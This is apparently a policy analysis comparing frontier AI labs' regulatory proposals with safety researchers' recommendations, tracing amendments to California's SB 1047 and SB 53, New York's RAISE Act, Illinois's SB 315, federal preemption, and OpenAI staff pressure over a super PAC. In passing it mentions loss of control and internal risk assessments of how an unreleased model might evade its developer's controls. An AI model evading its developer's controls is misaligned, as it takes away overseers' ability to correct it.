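| Power to halt development | Yes, and deployment too | Not for the federal evaluator | Deployment only | No US statute; the EU can restrict or recall a model |

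Google is harder to classify. ARI lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs that have published a federal blueprint. Google also publishes a safety framework and made the Seoul promise, and Hassabis has called for a standards body. But Google has been warier about liability. In its March 2025 comments to the White House, it argued that developers often have little control over how others use their models, and it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

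OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree with the researchers on measures that require labs to disclose information. They agree less with the researchers on measures that would let someone outside a lab stop it. Neither company proposes licensing labs, although OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested it to the US Senate in May 2023.

Even when labs' proposals use the same terms, the duties can differ substantially. Under OpenAI's plan, an auditor would check whether a lab follows its own framework and has adequate internal controls. Khan points out that this doesn't test whether the lab's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Anthropic would have an outside evaluator read the unredacted report and publish a review stating any disagreement with the lab's main claims, including its risk estimate. Anthropic's approach is closer to what a safety researcher would want, because a lab can follow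 its own rules perfectly and still be wrong about the danger.

Labs' proposals differ most from safety research on halting models. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests frontier models, to evaluate each one before release. But under this proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

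Anthropic's framework describes how an agency could fine a lab, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one that is already in use. It presents these powers as options, suggests possible limits such as making the agency go to court, and says that policymakers could start with something lighter. Dario Amodei is firmer in an accompanying essay, which the Assembly committee quotes. He argues that the government should block or reverse a release if a model fails to meet high safety standards. Bengio and colleagues want an agency to be able to stop a lab from training a model, a power that neither document would grant.

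OpenAI moved somewhat closer in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say who would have the power to enforce them.

Bengio and colleagues also want about a third of AI research funding to go to safety. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. Neither lab's list of duties for developers includes a minimum share of spending on safety, which might be the most expensive of the researchers' requests for a lab.

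Some of the labs' proposals also have no obvious basis in safety research. OpenAI's blueprint would preempt state laws that cover the same frontier risks. The main attraction of a single national rulebook for a company is simpler compliance, though it may also be sensible policy. Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the tests and qualified assessors meant to replace them would take years to develop. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the specific functions that the federal law covers.

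### Research or existing practice?

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other labs already followed. In a later post about complying with the law, it asked for a federal framework "enshrining these practices". One reading is that safety research led to the law, as evaluators proposed frameworks, labs tried them out, and a legislature then made them compulsory. A less flattering reading is that Anthropic wanted its rivals held to what it already did, a motive that also came up in Wei and colleagues' interviews.

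For safety frameworks, both readings can be true, because the existing practice came out of research. The readings diverge only where researchers recommend something the labs don't already do.

Most such cases favour the less flattering reading. Researchers have recommended licensing labs and requiring a minimum share of spending to go to safety, but neither company proposes either measure. OpenAI does propose evaluation by CAISI, but frontier labs already submit models to CAISI voluntarily. OpenAI also says openly that it is building on existing rules. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states try out a law and Congress then adopts it nationally. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as common features of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and all three reappear in the blueprint.

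Anthropic also borrows from state law, taking its definition of catastrophic risk and its 15-day limit for reporting incidents from SB 53. Labs wrote frameworks, states copied the practice into law, and labs now cite those laws as the consensus on which Congress should build. A match between a lab's proposal and the law is therefore very weak evidence of what safety research supports.

The power to block a release is the best evidence on the other side, since Anthropic doesn't currently give any agency a formal veto over its models. In 2024 the company wanted to develop third-party testing by trial and error before deciding on standards, but by June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules, saying that dangers which had once been abstract were "clearly here". If that is the real reason, evidence about what models can do changed what the company asks for.

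Self-interest could also explain why a lab would propose a legal veto. ARI says that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A lab in that position might prefer a statute with listed grounds for blocking a release, equal treatment of competitors and a right to go to court, all of which Anthropic suggests. A legal veto is a large concession compared with having no regulator, but it could be an improvement on unexplained refusals.

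Research has not shown that some of what the labs propose works. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, though OpenAI's plan depends on measuring both. Hadfield describes current methods of testing models by attacking them as largely ad hoc. Researchers can have good reason to recommend compulsory testing without knowing what a passing score should be.

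Safety research has clearly supplied the list of dangers. OpenAI names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's four categories are nearly the same. Khan calls this narrow focus defensible, because it covers the worst outcomes, but also convenient. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Rules on harms like these are the ones that impose steady costs on a company selling products, so a lab can save money by closely following safety researchers on which risks matter most.

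## Did the labs support the laws that safety researchers wanted?

The labs mostly did not support these laws, at least while the laws were strong. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after amendments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. The bills had changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026, so OpenAI's endorsement does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind.

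### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to have a safety protocol before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check compliance under standards set by a new state board.

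For a first offence, the bill's fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later offences 30%, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the maximum fines would be $50 million and then $150 million.

Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. The first version required a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Critics also worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In response, Wiener added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and limited key duties to models that the developer controls, according to the Carnegie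 Endowment (2024).

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if amended. It asked Wiener, among other things, to drop a planned state division for frontier models and to restrict the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. In August he dropped the division, narrowed the power to sue, and said publicly that he had accepted some of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Other critics had asked for similar changes, so Anthropic may not have been decisive. Still, no other change to these bills is documented by both a lab's request and a legislator's acknowledgement.

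Most of the other labs opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage, though its own federal blueprint now includes both measures. Google DeepMind warned that pre-deployment evaluations and state oversight could fragment regulation, and it urged alignment with federal efforts instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), an advocacy group's record of labs' positions. Meta also lobbied against the bill, while Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it.

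Some of the bill's critics came from outside industry. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, said it would "shackle open-source development", and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also had concerns. But most of the opponents were from industry. By the end, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

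Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that regulation should rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do. Trade associations had made the same point about model size while the bill was being debated, so his message partly matched industry's arguments. But that point can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed a bill that also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

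### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, began in early 2025 with little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. Its sponsors were the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0.

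In July, after an expert group convened by Newsom published its report, Wiener added the bill's binding requirements for labs. Labs would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors from 2030. Wiener's office described the requirements as codifying voluntary commitments that California's labs had already made. Wiener called the text a "working draft" and invited feedback, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

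Companies gave plenty of feedback, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper columns, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August, Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

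By then SB 53 was with the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which twice a year decides in secret which of several hundred bills go forward. The committee passed it on 29 August without the audit requirement. Legislators amended it again on 5 September, making dozens of additions and deletions.

The Assembly privacy committee's analysis lists what the bill had lost since July. It also reprints a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, all trade associations, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wrote after the 5 September changes, so the letter is good evidence of what they wanted then, but it doesn't reliably show which earlier changes they had requested. The table lists the main amendments and any known views on them.

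| Subject | July text | Final text | Views on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Newsom's expert group had stressed independent evaluation; no one has admitted asking for the cut |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | The associations thought even $1 million excessive for a paperwork error |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the lab | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office | The associations feared leaks and found quarterly summaries too frequent |
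| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Safety advocates objected |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million | Anthropic liked the exemption for smaller firms; the associations disliked thresholds based on company size |
| Updating who the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice | None known |
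| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks | The associations wanted no special rules for AI |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith | The associations worried about punishing honest mistakes |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted | None known |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | The privacy committee's chair thought 100 too high |

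Other amendments narrowed definitions, excluded publicly available information, and required a much shorter report from frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

The committee gives one reason for the narrowing, "to address opposition concerns". This is decent evidence that opponents influenced the text, because the legislative staff behind the statement had followed the bill and had no obvious reason to flatter industry. But the committee does not say which opponents prompted which amendments. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, a spokesperson replied that the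 office was "unable to answer".

The most important question about SB 53 is who got the audits removed, and the answer is not documented. A letter from OpenAI reached Newsom 18 days before the audits disappeared, but it asked for an exemption for labs that had joined other schemes, not for the audits to be removed. The final bill contains a weaker form of that exemption, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead if it is at least as strict. The EU code doesn't qualify. OpenAI may have won that clause, or legislators may have wanted to leave room for a national standard.

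The cut in the penalty is easier to attribute to industry in general, because every company that might be fined benefits from lower fines. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. For Google, it was negligible both before and after the cut. In their letter, the associations call the remaining $1 million disproportionate and ask for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state can impose a penalty. They clearly wanted weaker penalties, but it would be a guess to say they proposed the new figure.

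Moving the internal risk assessments out of public view is easier to defend than most of the list. A detailed account of how an unreleased model might evade its developer's controls could help an attacker, and Newsom's experts had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But the committee points out that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. Under the final text, the state gets some information about those risks, but outside researchers get none unless the lab chooses to share it.

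The committee notes that third parties such as red-teamers and auditors also no longer count as whistleblowers under the law. The associations objected to special whistleblower rules, so they may have prompted this change, but the objection alone doesn't show that they did.

The higher revenue threshold is hard to explain simply as a result of lobbying by big labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were far above both the old and new thresholds, so the change affected them only by exempting possible rivals. The three associations argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing China's DeepSeek, and Newsom's experts had said much the same. Startups and their investors, who had been among the loudest opponents of SB 1047, gained most from the change.

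The amendment with the clearest known source made the bill stricter. At a hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener why an incident had to kill or injure 100 people before it counted as a catastrophe. He later lowered the threshold to 50. Mebust said "We had to pick a number" when explaining the figure.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last big round of amendments. It may have held out for a weaker bill, or the company, which had been helping with the drafting, may have waited for a text that was unlikely to change again. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic doesn't ask for the audits to be restored. It does contrast SB 53 favourably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a more critical view of the earlier bill than Amodei's letter to Newsom had suggested.

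Safety researchers' organisations supported the narrower bill as well. The committee's list of supporters includes Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, required safety frameworks and gave labs 72 hours to report an incident. It would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Officials could read most of what a lab had redacted from its published safety plan, whereas California's law gives the state no right to see redacted material.

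Few labs opposed the bill in their own names, but the industry groups Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA opposed it. Meta had links to all three groups, and Google to some of them. The groups argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's whole text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back some of their provisions, including the 72-hour limit. The compromise dropped the bar on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version she agreed to sign in December.

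Sources disagree about whether New York's law still requires audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit requirement was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the law kept a single audit, required when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. By either account, the law does not require yearly audits. Hochul's role in the rewrite is documented, but it is much less clear who persuaded her.

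### SB 315 in Illinois

Yearly audits finally became law in Illinois when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the bill, which passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Labs must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The audits begin in 2028.

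Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI changed its position and endorsed the bill too, after pressure from inside and outside the company. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They said compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. TechNet worried that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

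The associations have a point about standards, but under SB 315 an auditor checks whether a lab has kept the promises in its own framework, not how safe a model has to be. That is closer to ordinary auditing. The NYU center points out a weakness that seems bigger to me, which is that several labs write their frameworks in language too vague to check, for example that they "may" consult outside experts. A lab can easily pass this kind of audit by promising very little.

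The audit clause failed in California and was narrowed or dropped in New York before it survived in Illinois, where two of the three leading labs supported it. Their support might have been enough to save it, but so might either of two earlier developments. Two other states had already made safety frameworks a normal legal duty, and Anthropic had declared its model Mythos too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Didech cited Mythos at the signing.

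### California's audit laws of 2026

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. Neither requires labs to hire an auditor, so the labs' positions on them are weak evidence of whether they supported what safety researchers wanted. One was SB 813, which Fathom sponsored and which creates a scheme for approving outside auditors. An earlier version offered labs legal protection, but the signed version did not.

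The other bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, concerns the auditors themselves. It originally would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Business groups objected, as the trade associations did in Illinois, that the profession had no agreed standards. This is a slightly odd reason to oppose a register, since rules for auditors would be an obvious place to start if the profession is too immature for compulsory audits.

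### Federal preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws divides the labs more sharply than any state bill. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific rules. The Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed it, arguing that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards. OpenAI, Google and Meta all favoured federal rules that would override the states'. No federal law on frontier safety existed at the time, so the moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place.

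President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an executive order that told agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws, for example by withholding federal money or going to court. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* calls the order legally dubious. The institute is an opponent, but it is at least true that such an order doesn't repeal state laws by itself, and the laws in California and New York remained law.

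The proposals of June 2026 offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan bill with the three-year preemption clause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "reverse federalism" blueprint came out in the same week. Copying the state laws before overriding them is far better than the moratorium for anyone who wants safety rules, although it would also stop a fourth state from going further.

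Anthropic's position has moved a little towards federal regulation. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that a federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and the Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from its earlier defence of the states. I think that reading is harsh, because a company can want a national law and still object to abolishing state laws before there is one.

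### The labs' records side by side

The Future of Life Institute has tracked these positions since 2025 as part of an index that grades AI companies on safety. The table draws on the institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (November 2025) and *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), with corrections from the legislative record.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
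| SB 1047 (2024) | Concerns, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed the amended bill | No stance on the bill; sought an exemption | Silent; TechNet opposed it unless amended | No public stance |
| RAISE (2025) | Welcomed the rewritten version | Welcomed the rewritten version | Linked trade groups opposed | Linked trade groups opposed |
| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Endorsed | Silent; CCIA opposed | Silent; CCIA opposed |
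| Federal preemption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The institute itself registered support for SB 53, and its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, applauded the signing in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025). The seven experts who graded the companies in 2026 included Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which had sponsored the bill. A company that opposed SB 53 was therefore graded partly by people who had campaigned for it. The entries underlying the grades cite news reports and letters, so readers can check the evidence without relying on the grades.

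The grades are of little use here anyway, because the panel counted lobbying as just one of ten indicators in a section on sharing information, alongside others such as publishing a chatbot's instructions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B- for that section in 2026, even though OpenAI and Google had taken opposite sides on the Illinois bill, Google through an association.

The institute also makes errors of emphasis. It lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53 and files Lehane's letter to Newsom under preemption. This is technically fair, since the letter proposed a general compliance rule. But Lehane sent it while SB 53 was awaiting a decision in committee, and granting his request would have let OpenAI satisfy the bill by joining a scheme elsewhere. The institute also says TechNet opposed SB 53, while the Assembly committee lists TechNet as opposed unless amended.

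Google's record is the hardest to judge because trade associations took many of the positions in it. An association's letter shows what its members could agree on or at least tolerate, but not whether Google's policy staff, let alone Google DeepMind's, asked for it. But Google can speak for itself, as it did against SB 1047. In Illinois, two of its main competitors publicly broke with the associations, and I found no sign that Google did.

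xAI has hardly any record after Musk's support for SB 1047. The institute found no public stance from the company on SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 or preemption.

### Was the problem only the drafting?

Labs that opposed these bills usually said they supported safety rules but objected to the bill's wording or to having a different version in each state. Some of their drafting complaints were valid. A bill should specify what happens when a third party modifies an open model, and SB 1047's amendments on fine-tuning improved it. The associations were also right that Newsom's experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size.

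Such complaints can be tested by looking at what critics do after a legislator fixes the draft. By 5 September 2025, SB 53 required no audits and far less public disclosure, and its maximum penalty was a tenth of the original. The three associations thanked Wiener for the improvements but remained opposed unless he made more. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but these associations had clearly read the new text, because they discussed it in detail. Their remaining demands included a narrower duty to report and no new whistleblower rules, both of which concern what the law should do.

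The patchwork argument has more merit. Reporting the same incident to three states on three timetables wastes effort that could go into dealing with it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frontier AI rules differ on reporting deadlines and on whom they cover, even though many share the same basic approach. But the differences among the three state laws are modest, partly because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. A lab that meets the strictest deadline and commissions the Illinois audit has done most of what all three laws require.

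Anthropic also made the patchwork argument, but endorsed SB 53 in the same letter because powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", so a lab could hold this view without opposing a state bill. In September 2025 Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, called OpenAI's version of the argument disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint sets out such principles, and its endorsement in Illinois is hard to reconcile with wanting fewer bills, but neither shows what the company wanted in 2025.

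### Half a loaf

The other reply is that compromise worked, because a law that requires labs to publish frameworks and follow them does more for safety than a vetoed bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the weaker SB 53. Dean Ball, who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance of Newsom signing SB 53 at about 75% in early September 2025, after the audit requirement had been removed. On this view, the labs and associations that pushed for a narrower bill helped safety advocates, whatever their motives.

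The argument that compromise was necessary may be right about SB 1047, though there is no way to test whether the veto could have been avoided. It is less convincing about the late cuts to SB 53. By July the bill had already dropped the liability rules and the power to block releases, which had caused most of the trouble in 2024. The provisions legislators removed after that were mostly smaller, and the audits among them were not due until 2030. Newsom's own experts had made it politically easier for him to accept them. Newsom, whose office took part in the negotiations, may have privately insisted on the cuts, which would mean the compromise was necessary, but nobody involved has said that he did.

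The weaker law also affected what other states did next. In New York, Hochul could use California's wording to replace a tougher bill that had already passed both chambers. Illinois legislators started from much the same wording but added the audits that California had dropped.

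## Can researchers inside a lab change its position?

Researchers inside a lab can probably change its position, but the clearest examples are small concessions. In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI employees objected to an Illinois bill the company supported and to the company's links with a super PAC. By mid-June, OpenAI's leaders had conceded on both. Outside critics, a rival lab and state politics were pushing OpenAI in the same direction, so any claim that the employees caused the change depends on the exact order of events.

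### The OpenAI dispute

The bill, SB 3444, would have shielded AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied even if a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that a developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill contained no way to enforce it.

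The super PAC Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount in 2026.

The events of 2026 happened in this order:

- **31 March:** The first quarter ends without the Brockmans' second gift. Leading the Future had told The New York Times in February to expect it by then, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.
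- **9 April:** The magazine WIRED reports on OpenAI's support for SB 3444, a date given in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.
- **Mid-April:** Anthropic says that it opposes SB 3444.
- **April to mid-May:** OpenAI employees express disappointment about the company's support for the bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.
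- **May, exact day unknown:** At a tense meeting, employees press Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future.
- **Week ending 15 May:** OpenAI tells the Illinois Senate that it does not support the liability shield. It also endorses SB 315, the bill with compulsory outside audits, as Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*, records.
- **28 May:** Build American AI, a nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, supports the Illinois safety bill but criticises its audit clause. Brockman denies the same day that OpenAI funds the super PAC, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.
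- **1 June:** OpenAI publishes a statement distancing itself from Leading the Future. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gives employees a preview, as Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported.
- **About 11 June:** Brockman tells staff on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that he has no plans to give the super PAC more money.
- **15 July:** WIRED reports that OpenAI employees have given money to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.
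- **30 September:** The New York Times reveals Brockman's June message.
- **1 October:** OpenAI dismisses three employees.

News of the donations came out in July and news of Brockman's decision at the end of September, but he had told staff about five weeks before WIRED published its report. The Guardrails Alliance says that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI led to his reversal. The objections that staff raised in May may have done so, but the donations are a less likely cause, despite the order in which the news came out.

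Brockman had also missed the first date for the gift before the Illinois dispute began. He may have been late, or staff may already have been complaining privately about the super PAC. He announced the decision to staff in a June message, but he could have made it months earlier.

The timing of the May meeting is less clear. If it took place after the week ending 15 May, it cannot have caused the switch to SB 315. This matters less because the employee who described the meeting to Transformer said that staff had used it to press OpenAI about the super PAC. Staff had complained about SB 3444 earlier, before OpenAI disowned the liability shield. The order of events therefore allows for staff influence on both decisions.

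### The bargaining-power argument

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) explains why executives might give way to their researchers. Frontier labs need highly specialised researchers to build better models, and very few people are good enough. In 2025 labs competed for the best of them with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, which set when their shares become theirs to keep. If a researcher is unhappy with the company's politics, another lab will gladly hire them. It may be cheaper for an executive to change the company's position on a bill than to replace the researcher.

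Researchers can influence a lab's position without resigning or even threatening to, as long as executives believe they might leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. The investor has money at stake and no obvious reason to exaggerate the staff's power, so this is decent evidence that people close to OpenAI take the risk of losing researchers seriously.

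In November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees and managers threatened to quit unless the company rehired Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed as chief executive. He was back within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The episode shows that staff have power, but not that they will use it for safety, since they were defending their chief executive against the board that oversaw him.

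The argument that researchers have bargaining power is weaker for safety researchers than for researchers in general. Several of the employees who criticised Leading the Future by name, or gave money to its rival, work on alignment or on AI's harms to society. A lab that loses them may still be able to train its next model on time. OpenAI had already disbanded three teams that worked on long-term safety or on preparing for AGI, which suggests that it could accept losing some of these people. Safety researchers probably have the most bargaining power when the people who make models more capable share their complaint.

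Researchers might also persuade executives without bargaining. If a researcher shows Altman that a model can break into computer networks, and he then decides the law should require audits, her research has influenced the company's position even if her leaving would not have mattered to the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company bases its positions mainly on what it observes in its own models and on how fast they are improving. Curi contrasts this with the idea of a staff rebellion, but the two are partly compatible, since researchers measure those capabilities.

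### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI publicly changed its position on liability, although it called the change a clarification. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because it contributed to common safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the liability shield for an endorsement. In April a spokesperson had praised the bill's approach for reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. That comment didn't mention the shield either, so Niedermeyer may be technically right. But the shield was what made the bill controversial, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI's lobbyists had overlooked it.

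A commenter on Miller's post suggested that the bill's generous wording was meant only to leave room for negotiation. Dür and De Bièvre warn about such opening demands. If OpenAI never expected to get the shield, giving it up was a smaller concession than it looked.

The 1 June statement gave employees what they had asked for at the meeting. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group speaks for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

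It is less clear whether OpenAI changed anything besides its public message. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future in 2025, which the statement omits. Transformer obtained a 3 May text message in which Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, named OpenAI as one of four funders of his project. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of lying.

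Brockman's message is the closest thing to a direct admission that staff influenced his decision. He wrote that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". But he was writing to those same people and had good reason to sound sympathetic, and he said only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". The decision cost OpenAI nothing and saved the Brockmans $25 million. By the company's own account, OpenAI's position didn't change, because the couple had donated in a personal capacity.

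None of this is known to have changed a legal text. SB 315 already required audits when OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic had supported an earlier version, SB 3261, since at least April. The effect on outcomes is also uncertain. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass even with OpenAI's support. OpenAI's support may have helped the audit clause in SB 315 survive, since both labs endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Leading the Future lost a large gift but had other rich donors.

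### Would it have happened anyway?

Outside criticism made the liability shield an embarrassment to OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This criticism came in the same few weeks as the internal complaints and could have been enough on its own to make OpenAI drop the shield.

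Lehane explained the wider change as strategy. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said states such as California were going to regulate AI anyway and the only question was how. He wanted the big states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. He also thought a role for government would give the public confidence in AI at a time of growing opposition to it. Curi's sources close to the companies similarly say that executives who see some regulation as inevitable try to shape it rather than simply resist it.

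This strategy explains why OpenAI would endorse a safety law in Illinois, but it doesn't explain as well why the company would endorse audits. Neither California nor New York requires annual audits, so a company that wanted matching laws had a reason to ask Illinois to leave them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often clashed with OpenAI, expected it to do that and said he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the company had made a "deliberate reset" after realising that some of its earlier tactics weren't working. His account is useful because he had no wish to flatter OpenAI, but he was guessing about its reasons.

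Google faced the same public opinion, state legislatures and elections as OpenAI, yet it stayed silent on SB 315 while a trade association it belongs to opposed the bill. Pressures that both companies faced therefore cannot fully explain why only OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI differed from Google in that its staff had complained openly, but it had also just backed an unpopular bill, and its president was funding an unpopular super PAC. Staff influence may have contributed to the endorsement, but the comparison cannot separate it from these other differences.

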